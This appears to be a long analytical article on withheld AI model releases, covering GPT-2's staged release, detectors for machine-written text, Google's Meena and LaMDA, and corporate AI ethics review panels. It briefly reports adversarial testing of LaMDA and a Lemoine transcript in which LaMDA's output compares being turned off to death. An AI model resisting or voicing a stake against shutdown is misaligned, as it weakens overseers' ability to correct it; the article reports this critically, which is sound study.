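The delay could easily have been shorter, since much of it depended on other groups choosing not to release their own models. Zellers and colleagues had a Grover model as large as the full GPT-2 by the end of May. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had released a model of that size.

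Such restraint is more likely to fail as the number of groups grows. If six groups have a copy, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it within a few months, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most inclined to act, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI got a better result than this calculation suggests because the groups were not independent. They talked to one another, and some deliberately waited for OpenAI.

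The harder objection is that the delay stopped some people but not those most likely to do serious harm. Howard thought these were foreign governments trying to influence an election, for whom $100,000 is a small expense. Zelikman conceded the point in his essay defending OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

For spammers, harassers and small political groups, $50,000 and weeks of specialised work are still real obstacles. Leahy's failure shows that the work was difficult even with free hardware. Withholding GPT-2 probably kept a model of that quality from such people for about six months, but it can't have done much to stop a state. The effect couldn't have lasted, since by 2024 training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20, according to Willison (2024).

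### Delays for later models

The time between a withheld model and an open counterpart varied widely in the following years. Each interval in the table starts when the developer announced the model. OpenAI let some people use GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 on its servers in the meantime, so in those cases it withheld only the weights.

| Withheld model | Open counterpart | Interval | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
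| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Close: same size and similar scores on most tests |
| Meena, January 2020 | Facebook's BlenderBot, April 2020 | 3 months | Close: also an open-ended chatbot, and Facebook's raters preferred it |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 12 months | Weak: 6 billion parameters against 175 billion |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Close in size and general ability, but Meta gave the full weights only to approved researchers |
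| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | Fair: similar quality for many pictures, less reliable with complicated requests |
| Imagen, May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 months | Fair: weaker at following detailed descriptions and at lettering |

These matches are rough. Facebook's researchers, for example, had no access to Meena, so they could compare BlenderBot only with conversations Google had published. GPT-3 took the longest to match, probably because a model of its size cost much more to train.

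A much weaker copy can also meet much of the demand. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, noted in 2022 that DALL·E mini, a cruder open model, had become far more viral than DALL·E 2. If a prankster needs only a rough picture, withholding the better model delays them only until the first rough copy appears.

Withholding may even encourage replication by leaving a reward for whoever publishes first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar reasoning in an October 2022 email to his board, which Willison (2026) reproduced after it came out in a lawsuit. Altman proposed releasing an open model about as capable as GPT-3 and said that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". He was thinking about competitors and their funding rather than misuse, but if he was right, a company that withholds a model should expect more people to try to copy it.

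### What people do with the time

Howard defended a delay by comparing it to the custom in computer security of warning people before publishing the details of a flaw. An attack that comes without such warning is called a zero-day, and Howard did not want zero-days to become normal in AI.

The analogy with software flaws is weaker than it looks, because developers can fix a flaw and know when they have finished. There is no similar fix for readers' tendency to believe what they read, and OpenAI never said how much preparation would be enough.

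Zhang thought publicity was the right preparation. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin's officials could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society survived because everyone had heard of it. If GPT-2 needed a delay at all, Zhang wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

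Zelikman thought text was different from pictures because people use it for most of what they tell one another, whereas pictures usually just support a written or spoken claim. He also disliked the ways readers might adapt. Websites could verify everyone's identity, but Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users, and people would lose some anonymity. Readers could decide to trust only people they knew, but that would reinforce echo chambers. Longer posts might be harder to fake, but only until the models improved. Zelikman wanted new laws instead, and he would have accepted a delay of a set number of months if he had believed that any particular number would be enough to get them. OpenAI did testify to Congress about synthetic media that June, but nine months is a very short time to pass legislation.

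Researchers made better use of the delay. Kreps and McCain, who ran the Cornell surveys, later wrote that it had allowed for monitoring and safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues describe GLTR, a tool that highlights statistically suspicious words and raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. In another experiment, paid online workers did no better than chance at the same task, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better. These studies suggest that training helps readers, but only a tiny share of the people who might encounter a fake took part in them.

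### Whether defenders need the model

Zellers and colleagues argued that withholding a generator makes it harder to prepare defences, because the best detector of text from their generator, Grover, was one built from Grover itself. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on new ones. Against the largest version of Grover, a detector built from the same model was right 92% of the time, while no detector built from another model did better than about 70%. They concluded that if laboratories kept their generators private, the public would have little defence against people who built their own.

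Some of that advantage came from size. The winning detector had about four times as many parameters as its largest rival. Among detectors of roughly equal size, the one based on Grover scored 80%, against 70% for GPT-2 and 68% for BERT, a Google model designed to analyse text. OpenAI then got about 95% accuracy on GPT-2's output with RoBERTa, which cannot readily write articles. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this partly contradicted Grover's result. They agreed that releasing a model helps defenders, but argued that it also "enables misuse itself" and that "defenses are not impenetrable".

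Defenders can also learn a lot from samples of a model's writing. When Zellers and colleagues trained a detector on only a few dozen or a few hundred articles by the largest Grover, it did no better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles by the next-largest version raised its accuracy to about 78%. OpenAI similarly found that a detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was 79% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 96% for one trained on the largest model's own text.

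These results favour a staged release. A small public model and samples from the larger ones give defenders most of what they need, and OpenAI had provided both by May. The remaining gap in accuracy still matters, because OpenAI thought a working detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. But nobody had come near that figure, even with the full weights.

### The cost to research and users

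Zhang worried that other laboratories might copy OpenAI's secrecy. He argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's work without having to repeat it, and that openness also kept them honest. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate GPT-2's results. Zhang trusted OpenAI's figures because it had published earlier work, but he pointed out that a less scrupulous laboratory could use the same excuse to avoid scrutiny.

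Critics also objected that access was unequal. Howard noted that organisations without about $100,000 to spend could not use the technology at full scale, and that it would remain "abstract and mysterious" to the people it might affect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had received access to the full model before OpenAI published its research. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and supported the decision, told Zelikman's readers that he was sad for the tinkerers who could have built applications or start-ups with GPT-2. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* later credited the open-source community with finding practical products for models that well-funded teams had built.

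The best reply is that a company can release a withheld model later but cannot take back one it has released. In a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes, OpenAI used this reasoning to defend hosted access to its later models, arguing that nobody can adjust access to a released model if it turns out to have harmful applications. This is a good reason to wait while evidence comes in, but not to wait forever, because it would apply equally well on every later day, whatever the evidence showed.

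Contracts can also reduce the loss. Zelikman suggested sharing the model with non-profit institutions for defined research projects, and OpenAI began to arrange such partnerships in May. The partnerships helped four institutions that OpenAI chose.

Withholding GPT-2 probably hindered researchers only modestly, since they had the smaller versions throughout and a full-size substitute for the last 75 days. The harm Zhang feared, that others would copy the secrecy, is harder to estimate because it would affect research unrelated to GPT-2.

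### What three other developers chose

Hugging Face, the start-up that waited for OpenAI before publishing its own large model, released a demonstration chatbot based on GPT-2 in May 2019. According to Lawfare, it limited the release and also warned the public, describing how people could misuse the system and suggesting ways to recognise other people's deceptive chatbots.

Rowan Zellers's group published Grover's code and smaller models but shared the largest model only with researchers who applied. Zellers defended this policy in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He thought the immediate danger was limited because propaganda must stay on message, and steering Grover took a lot of human labour. He also argued that a serious adversary could train something bigger, since Grover had cost only $35,000, with $25,000 spent on two weeks of computing and $10,000 on data. More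 than 30 teams received the largest model. Zellers admitted that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his group had made up the rules by itself. He did not discuss how Grover's public code gave the Brown students much of what they needed to copy GPT-2, which shortened OpenAI's delay in releasing that model.

The software company Salesforce described a model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, in *CTRL* (2019), and released all the trained versions that September. Its researchers argued that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. Before the release, they considered how the model might be misused in future and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, to review the plan. They also published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users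 to email them about what they were building.

Salesforce's model was easier to steer than GPT-2. A user could type an invented CNN web address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, and the model would write a story to match. The president was George W. Bush if the address contained 2007 and Barack Obama if it contained 2014. Zellers thought propagandists lacked this kind of control, and anyone could download Salesforce's model almost two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Salesforce's monitoring might have taught the company something for next time, but the company could not have recalled the model.

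### The charge that withholding was publicity

Many specialists doubted that OpenAI's staff believed their own argument. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. Howard summarised the hostile view among academics that GPT-2 was merely a larger version of an existing model, and that the only reason to keep it secret was to make it seem special.

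OpenAI had sought attention by emailing reporters and letting some of them try the model, and staff members later said that the decision was partly symbolic. But it also spent nine months paying for studies, negotiating with partners and publishing results that did not always help its case. If it had only wanted headlines, it could have stopped in February. Its staff most likely wanted publicity and were also worried about misuse.

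The desire for publicity gives outsiders a reason to discount evidence they cannot check, though it does not make any of the four claims false. In February, the evidence was mostly samples that OpenAI had picked. Zelikman defended the hype, arguing that laws need public pressure and that refusing outright to release the model would create more pressure than a short delay.

But publicity has a drawback that neither side discussed much. Howard observed that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that it can be done. By announcing GPT-2, publishing its design and displaying its best output, OpenAI showed every capable group that a copy was worth attempting. Saying nothing would probably have delayed those groups for longer, but outsiders would not have known there was anything to prepare for.

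## Meena and LaMDA: withholding with no end date

OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 by the time Google announced its chatbot Meena on 28 January 2020. Google published a research paper and sample conversations, but did not release the model or set a date for doing so. Over the next two years, its researchers renamed the project LaMDA and made the model about fifty times larger, while executives turned down several proposals to let outsiders use it. The public first got access in August 2022, to a filtered version with three narrow functions. By then, the two researchers who had pushed hardest for a release had left the company.

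### How good Meena was

Google's researchers trained Meena on 341 gigabytes of text, about 40 billion words, from public social media conversations. It had 2.6 billion parameters, about 1.7 times as many as the largest GPT-2. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) includes a chat in which Meena wrote that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences". When asked about horses, it replied that they "go to Hayvard". The researchers searched the training data for this joke and did not find it.

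To compare Meena with other chatbots, paid judges decided whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation or vague, like "That's nice". The sensibleness and specificity score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Meena scored 79%. People scored 86%, falling short of 100% mainly because they are often vague too. The best of the rival chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" got 35% on a similar test.

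The score does not measure safety. An insult that made sense and suited the conversation could earn full marks. The tests also reveal little about how Meena would have responded to people like those who goaded Microsoft's Tay, because Adiwardana and colleagues never encouraged anyone to provoke it. During data collection, a separate program removed potentially toxic replies before the judges saw them. The researchers did not report how many it removed or missed.

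Even friendly testers could raise sensitive subjects with a chatbot. One tester told an earlier version of Meena about being "quite depressed" and asked to be cheered up. Meena told a joke about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, then repeated the punchline in reply after reply. The researchers printed the exchange as an example of repetition, which they later fixed with a simple rule.

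### What Google said in January 2020

In their announcement of Meena, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that safety and bias were a key focus and that, because of the difficulties involved, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". Google was separately evaluating the risks and benefits of sharing the model's weights, and might choose to release them "in the coming months" to help other researchers.

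Google seems never to have released the weights. Facebook's researchers still had no access to the model that April, when they released BlenderBot. Three years later, a Google spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred its wider release for various reasons. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Google had set no date for discussing the subject publicly again.

Google's decision to rule out a demo but not the weights makes more sense if it was worried about its name than if its main worry was harm to the public. It could have controlled a demo much more closely than copies of the weights, but a demo's worst replies would have appeared on a Google website. Alan Nichol argued in VentureBeat that week that Google clearly did not want a demo connected with its brand. He was a co-founder of Rasa, which made chatbot software that Meena might have competed with.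 He pointed out that Microsoft had released the weights of a similar chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that would have made it easy to talk to.

More charitably, Google may have trusted researchers more than the general public. Few people outside research laboratories could have run a model of Meena's size in 2020, but anyone could have used a demo.

The announcement may not reflect what its first author, Daniel Adiwardana, wanted. He is better known as Daniel De Freitas, the engineer who started Meena as a side project while working on YouTube. According to people who heard him at the time, he was one of two researchers who kept pressing Google to release the chatbot.

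### The proposals that executives turned down

Most of what outsiders know about these refusals comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, published on 7 March 2023, that describes four proposals. 9to5Google (2023) covered it the same day, and Fox Business republished it.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reported reason | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give outside researchers access | Refused | Not specified | Unnamed people |
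| Make a limited release, as OpenAI had done | Refused | Google's AI Principles on safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade |
| Add the chatbot to Google Assistant | Experiments, but no reported launch | Not specified | Unnamed people |
| Offer a public demo | Refused | Not specified | Unnamed people |

The unnamed people said executives had cited the company's standards for the safety and fairness of AI systems at least once. These sources may have meant the refusal Nemade described. Access for researchers and a limited release may have been the same proposal, since OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with selected researchers before publishing them.

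Nemade is the only former insider to give a named account of the Meena refusal. He was the chatbot's product manager but worked on it only until 2020, so he is a weaker witness to later events. In October 2023 he told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that the main obstacles were worries about public relations and the memory of Tay. "PR always top of mind for leaders," he said. This does not contradict what he told the Journal, because executives can cite a safety principle when they turn a proposal down and still be thinking mostly about press coverage. But it means the best witness to the stated reason did not consider it the whole reason.

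Google's spokesman did not deny the refusals. He called the researchers' work interesting for its time but did not list the "various reasons" or identify the reviewers, so it is unclear whether Google's internal review council had any part in the decision. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the two researchers who pressed for a release, declined to be interviewed. In a video published in January 2023, Shazeer said the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir" inside Google but did not elaborate.

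Nobody has publicly identified the people who said no. Fox Business refers only to "Google executives" and "Google leadership". It personally links only one executive to the question: Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, who declined to promise the two researchers that LaMDA would be released. He presumably had the power to make that promise, so he bears some responsibility for the outcome, but this does not show that he personally rejected any of the four proposals.

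### LaMDA's public debut and its safety tests

Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference in May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations. In one the model answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto, and in the other as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the recordings days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. Using recordings removed the risk of the model making a mistake on stage, but it also meant the audience could not test the model.

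In an accompanying post, *LaMDA*, Google listed the risks as absorbing bias, mirroring hateful speech and repeating misleading information, and called minimising them "our highest priority". 9to5Google reported that LaMDA was not yet in any product, although Google hoped to use it in Assistant, Search and its office software.

Google gave no figures for LaMDA's safety until January 2022, when Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described the system in detail. The largest version had 137 billion parameters. The researchers had turned Google's AI Principles into a long list of things the model should never write, including instructions for violence, medical and financial advice, slurs, conspiracy theories and support for a political candidate. They then trained it to follow the list:

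1. Paid workers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. They chatted normally, raised sensitive subjects or deliberately tried to make it break the rules.
2. Other workers marked each reply that broke a rule.
3. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these marks, so that it could assess its own draft replies.
4. For each new message, LaMDA drafted several replies, discarded those that it rated as too likely to be unsafe, and sent the best of the rest.

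To choose the best reply, the system also predicted whether each draft was sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness counted three times as much as either of the others.

In a separate part of its training, aimed at accuracy, LaMDA learned to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before replying. In one example, its first draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career began more than 50 years before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a mention of Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement.

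The table shows how these steps changed the results. The safety test used 1,458 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. A reply passed if, for every rule, at least two of three judges found no breach. The last column gives the share of factual replies that the judges could trace to a reliable source.

| Version | Safe replies | Factual replies with support |
|---|---|---|
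| 2 billion parameters, basic training | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, basic training | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| 137 billion parameters, basic training | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 137 billion, with safety and quality training | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion, with search and other tools as well | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Making the model nearly 70 times larger raised its safety score by only about three percentage points, while the extra training cut unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%. So Google's caution had some practical benefit, because the researchers used the time to make LaMDA considerably safer. People still did better than LaMDA on both measures, and the judges could find no support for more than a quarter of its factual replies.

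A failure rate of 4.8% is low for a research prototype but troubling for a product like Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. As a rough illustration, if one in a thousand of them had sent LaMDA a single hostile message a month, it would have produced about 24,000 unsafe replies each month. Many of those might have been mild, since Thoppilan and colleagues combined all their rules into one score, which counted a swear word the same as instructions for an assault.

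"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" acknowledged that its safety score did not cover slow harms, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot. It left the risk that LaMDA might manipulate people or exploit their trust to future research. It also acknowledged that its testers tended to find common problems and miss rare ones that could be more serious. The paper did not set a passing mark. It called its method a recipe for eventually making versions fit for particular products, and suggested that different uses might need different levels of safety.

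### Blake Lemoine and the release that may have been cancelled

Thoppilan and colleagues also warned that people treat human-sounding machines socially even when they know they are talking to a machine. The most famous example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), he began testing LaMDA for hate speech in autumn 2021. He grew concerned when it started producing text about its rights and personhood, and he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning capable of feeling. Tom's Hardware's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed LaMDA AI Chatbot Is Sentient* quotes a transcript in which LaMDA's output compared being turned off to death.

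Google replied that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support him. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that the company put him on leave in June 2022 after he published transcripts. Google dismissed him that summer for breaking its confidentiality policy, according to Fortune (2023).

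The transcripts are weak evidence of sentience. Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA play Mount Everest by giving it a single greeting in the mountain's voice, and judges found that 91% of its messages fitted the role. A model that can convincingly play a mountain can also convincingly play a machine that fears death, so its words alone cannot establish whether it feels anything.

Lemoine's claims may have affected a release. He told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but decided against it after his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. In a later interview with Futurism, he said Google had been about to release something in autumn 2022 and dropped it partly because of safety concerns he had raised.

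These versions disagree about the date and, to some extent, the reason. A staff row over sentience is mainly a problem for the company, but some of the other concerns Lemoine says he raised were about users. He said, for instance, that LaMDA's training to help people with their needs had led it to psychoanalyse them, which he considered dangerous because the system was not built to handle people in distress. He is the only known source for either version. The May version is somewhat more credible because he still worked at Google then. By autumn he had lost his job and could not have seen what executives decided.

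### AI Test Kitchen

At the May 2022 conference, Google did announce a restricted way to try LaMDA, an app called AI Test Kitchen. It opened on 25 August to small groups of people in the United States who had requested access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). If Lemoine's account of May is right, Google had presumably considered a broader or earlier release.

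The app was a form of hosted access with very little freedom. Users could choose from three activities:

- "Imagine It", in which they named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it in their imagination
- "List It", in which LaMDA broke a goal or topic into smaller tasks
- "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", an open-ended conversation in which LaMDA tried to stick to dogs even if the user changed the subject

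When Google (2022) opened the app to New Zealanders that October, it published some of what its testers had found by attacking the model. LaMDA could still stereotype people by gender or cultural background. It sometimes failed to reply to messages containing certain terms because it had trouble telling harmless uses from hostile ones. Google had added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content and for personal information. Users could also rate a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. The company said these protections had minimised the risk "but not eliminated it".

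By 2022, Google was willing to release a chatbot that it knew would sometimes offend people, as long as it had few users and a narrow range of topics. The proposals it refused in 2020 and 2021 included smaller steps than a full launch, and nobody has explained publicly why a similar compromise was unacceptable then. Better safety training may be part of the reason, but a demo limited to certain topics needed much less of it than an open-ended one.

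### Stated and reported reasons

In public, Google cited safety, bias and, from 2021, accuracy as reasons for its caution. Fox Business reports that insiders added two other motives, the company's reputation and its search-advertising business. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported these remarks from CNBC's account of the meeting. Gizmodo described their concern as one of trust, since a chatbot's mistakes might make people think less of Google's other products.

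Those remarks were about LaMDA in late 2022, so they are only indirect evidence of what executives thought about Meena in 2020. But they agree with Nemade's later account, and together they make it very likely that reputation mattered throughout.

The weight of each motive probably varied with the proposal. Safety and accuracy were reason enough to keep LaMDA out of Assistant, even without any concern for Google's image. Hundreds of millions of people used Assistant for answers they expected to be right, and LaMDA often stated things that nobody could verify.

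Google's refusal of a limited release is harder to explain by safety alone. A few dozen researchers who knew they were using an experimental chatbot would have been in little danger, and they could have found faults for Google to fix. They could also have embarrassed Google by publishing those faults. Safety is a stronger explanation if the team wanted to give researchers the weights, as OpenAI did, because someone could have leaked them. The reports do not specify what kind of access the team had in mind.

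Either motive would have been enough to withhold a public demo. The chatbot's replies could have harmed strangers, who could also have posted them online. Lemoine, who had little reason to flatter the company that dismissed him, gives some support to the safety explanation. He told Futurism that Google could have released something like its later chatbot Bard more than two years earlier, but had spent the time reducing invented facts and bias.

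There is less evidence that protecting the search business was a separate motive. Executives reportedly feared that public demos could hurt it, and that chatbots that summarise websites could take visitors from publishers and worsen Google's disputes with them. But nobody has linked either fear to a particular decision to withhold Meena or LaMDA.

Some of LaMDA's safety rules also served Google's reputation. One was to avoid opinions "likely to incite strong disagreement", which protects Google at least as much as its users. A company mainly worried about harm, rather than its reputation, has a reason to decide how safe a model must be and to release it when it gets there. Google measured LaMDA's safety but never published a target. The researchers could keep improving the chatbot without knowing whether any improvement would be enough for release.

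### Shazeer and De Freitas leave

Shazeer had joined the project after the Meena paper. He was a longtime engineer at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, and had helped invent the Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and LaMDA. He and De Freitas told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would transform how people searched the internet and used computers. As Google continued to refuse a public release, they began preparing to leave and start their own company.

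Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. They told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release their chatbot to the public. In the 2023 video, Shazeer said they had decided that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Their company released a chatbot service, Character.AI, in 2022. Users could create and talk to characters such as Socrates or a psychologist, with far more freedom than Google allowed in its conversations about dogs. The company later faced lawsuits over harm to young users. Google's LaMDA paper, published about two months after the pair founded the company, lists both men as authors, with a footnote recording that they did the work while at Google.

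## Who could say no: review panels at Google, Microsoft and IBM

Nobody outside Google knows which executives turned down Meena, or whose advice they took. But from 2018 the company had standing committees to judge the ethics of its AI projects, and Microsoft and IBM had similar ones. In September 2021, Reuters interviewed the three companies' AI ethics chiefs about projects that these panels had refused or restricted, and called the decisions vetoes. Euronews published the investigation as *Voice mimicry and mind control*, and NDTV published a longer version.

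Most of the decisions were about a customer's request or a planned feature, so there was no finished model to withhold. The main exception was Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft software that generates speech in a particular person's voice. Microsoft had already developed it when a panel began a debate that lasted more than two years.

### Who sat on the panels and what they could do

| Panel | Members | What reached it | Power | Who stood above it |
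|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen senior executives and engineers | The hardest cases, and those affecting several products | Could change or stop a project and set company policy | No higher panel |
| Google Cloud's "Iced Tea" | Engineers, managers and social scientists | Products for many customers | Could block features | The council |
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" | Four executives or about 20 staff, depending on the account | Custom systems for one customer | Could refuse a deal | The council |
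| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Uses that might seriously harm people or their rights | Could set conditions or advise refusal | The Aether Committee, then senior leaders |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 department leaders | Riskier projects from each business unit | Could refuse a request | A committee of senior leaders |

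Any Google employee could request a review, and staff also searched the list of planned projects for risky ones. A central team that included ethicists, social scientists and lawyers assessed each project and suggested changes. In *Putting our AI Principles into practice*, a 2020 presentation to the Japanese government, Google compared its use of precedents to case law. The central team settled most cases and sent the hardest to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the council could significantly change a project or stop it.

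Reuters reported that about 20 people sat on Lemonaid and voted, but Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes a committee of four senior executives who all had to agree. The larger number may include specialists who joined the discussion without a vote. The executives could refer a case they disagreed on to someone more senior, so one executive's objection was not necessarily final.

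Microsoft's system grew out of the Aether Committee, which its president, Brad Smith, and the researcher Eric Horvitz founded in 2016. The *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website lists three grounds for calling a use of AI sensitive. It might injure someone physically or psychologically, affect their legal position or their access to things like credit and jobs, or restrict their human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains what happened next:

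1. An employee reported the project through a central tool.
2. A "Responsible AI Champ", who did this work alongside another job, gathered the facts and looked for an earlier case that settled the question.
3. If there was none, or the case needed more expertise, the Champ took it to the Sensitive Uses panel.
4. The panel could refer it to the full Aether Committee, which advised the company's senior leaders. They decided new kinds of case with large effects.

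On the most important questions, Microsoft's panel could formally only advise, but its advice carried weight. Microsoft (2021) said it had processed more than 200 reviews since July 2019 and had declined to build some applications as a result. It did not publish the number of refusals.

For some generative systems, Microsoft used temporary study groups instead. According to Horvitz's website, such groups examined early versions of GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and OpenAI's GPT-4. They advised the product teams months before release, but the website does not mention whether they could stop a release.

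IBM's board gained authority over time. Its original task, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)". By early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it was turning down customers. IBM (2024) later described its mission as "governance and decision-making", under the oversight of a committee of the company's most senior leaders. Staff in each business unit dealt with low-risk projects and forwarded the rest. Reed (2024) explains in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* that some uses of AI needed the board's approval.

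### Custom Neural Voice

To make a voice with Microsoft's software, a customer first records an actor. The telephone company AT&T wanted a talking Bugs Bunny for a shop in Dallas, so an approved voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines. Microsoft's system used the recordings to learn to speak new sentences in the same voice. One neural network works out the sounds, including their tone and length, and another turns them into speech.

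Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the panel had to weigh restoring the speech of people with impairments against risks such as deepfake recordings of politicians. The panel debated the question for more than two years and consulted Smith. Crampton attributed the eventual approval to the panel, though Smith, as president, could presumably have overruled it.

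The panel approved a full release in February 2021, so the debate must have begun by early 2019, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-2. But according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Announces Limited Access to Its Neural Text-to-Speech AI* (2021), companies including AT&T and the insurer Progressive had used a preview of the software since September 2020. The language-learning company Duolingo had already given two of its cartoon characters synthetic voices. So for at least the last five months of the debate, the panel was deciding how widely to offer a product that some customers already had.

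Even the full release was limited. Microsoft called the software "generally available", but meant only that it was reliable enough for commercial use and that more of its data centres could run it. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* and Crampton's interview describe these conditions:

- Customers had to apply, and a team with trained Responsible AI Champs had to approve the purchase.
- The contract required the voice actor's consent.
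- The actor had to record a statement acknowledging that the customer was making a synthetic voice. Software checked that the same person had spoken the statement and the training recordings.
- Customers had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic unless this was obvious.
- Customers had to follow a code of conduct.

The recorded statement is probably the strongest of these protections. Somebody who had collected hours of a senator's speeches could not use them to make a voice unless the senator also recorded the statement. But once an actor has agreed, the statement does not limit what the customer can make the voice say, so Microsoft had to rely on its contracts and on having chosen honest customers. It was also working on a digital watermark to identify speech from the system, but this was not ready at the release.

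Nearly all of these controls depended on Microsoft hosting the model. If Microsoft had published the weights, anyone could have removed the check on the actor's voice and ignored the contract. The panel therefore vetoed release only in part. It let Microsoft sell the model's output but refused the unrestricted access that would have made misuse easiest.

Google's reviewers reached a similar position on synthetic speech, according to the company's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019). They assessed a research paper about a system that could learn a new voice from relatively little data. They concluded that the system had limited potential for misuse because it needed higher-quality recordings than most of those on the internet and listeners could still tell its speech from the real person's. They approved the paper but planned to withhold the code and the models because of the "risk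 of overall harm".

These two judgements are a little hard to reconcile, because publishing the code would have done little immediate harm if the system could not readily deceive anyone. The reviewers may have expected others to improve the system. After several more cases, the executive council adopted a general policy against open-source release of Google's text-to-speech models.

Reviewers at two companies independently chose to keep speech generation models on company servers, which suggests that they were responding to a real danger of impersonation. The choice also served both companies' commercial interests, because they sold speech generation as an online service and publishing the weights would have let customers get it elsewhere.

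### How they reasoned about other kinds of AI

The panels' refusals on credit scoring, emotion recognition and face recognition did not involve generative models. They do show what reviewers found persuasive.

Google Cloud expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October 2020, the Lemonaid committee unanimously rejected a financial company's request for such a system because it would have to learn from past lending and might repeat past discrimination. The committee had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year. Committee member Tracy Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales were eager for a general ruling. Lemonaid then suspended all such deals until researchers found better ways to prevent bias.

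Reviewers objected to emotion recognition partly because the systems might not work. Google's council held back new services that inferred feelings from faces, because people in different cultures associate expressions with different emotions. Iced Tea blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that the Cloud unit had planned to add to a tool. Microsoft later withdrew its emotion recognition from general sale, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are (Microsoft, 2022).

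Early in the pandemic, a client wanted IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's review board considered whether a less intrusive method would work, and decided that manual checks would suffice and would avoid storing photographs for an AI database.

A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for face recognition for traffic stops, for check-in at prisons and for tracking prisoners inside them. Microsoft's panel refused to support its use in traffic stops because the technology made mistakes in uncontrolled settings, which could lead to wrongful arrests. The panel allowed a trial of the two prison uses under human supervision.

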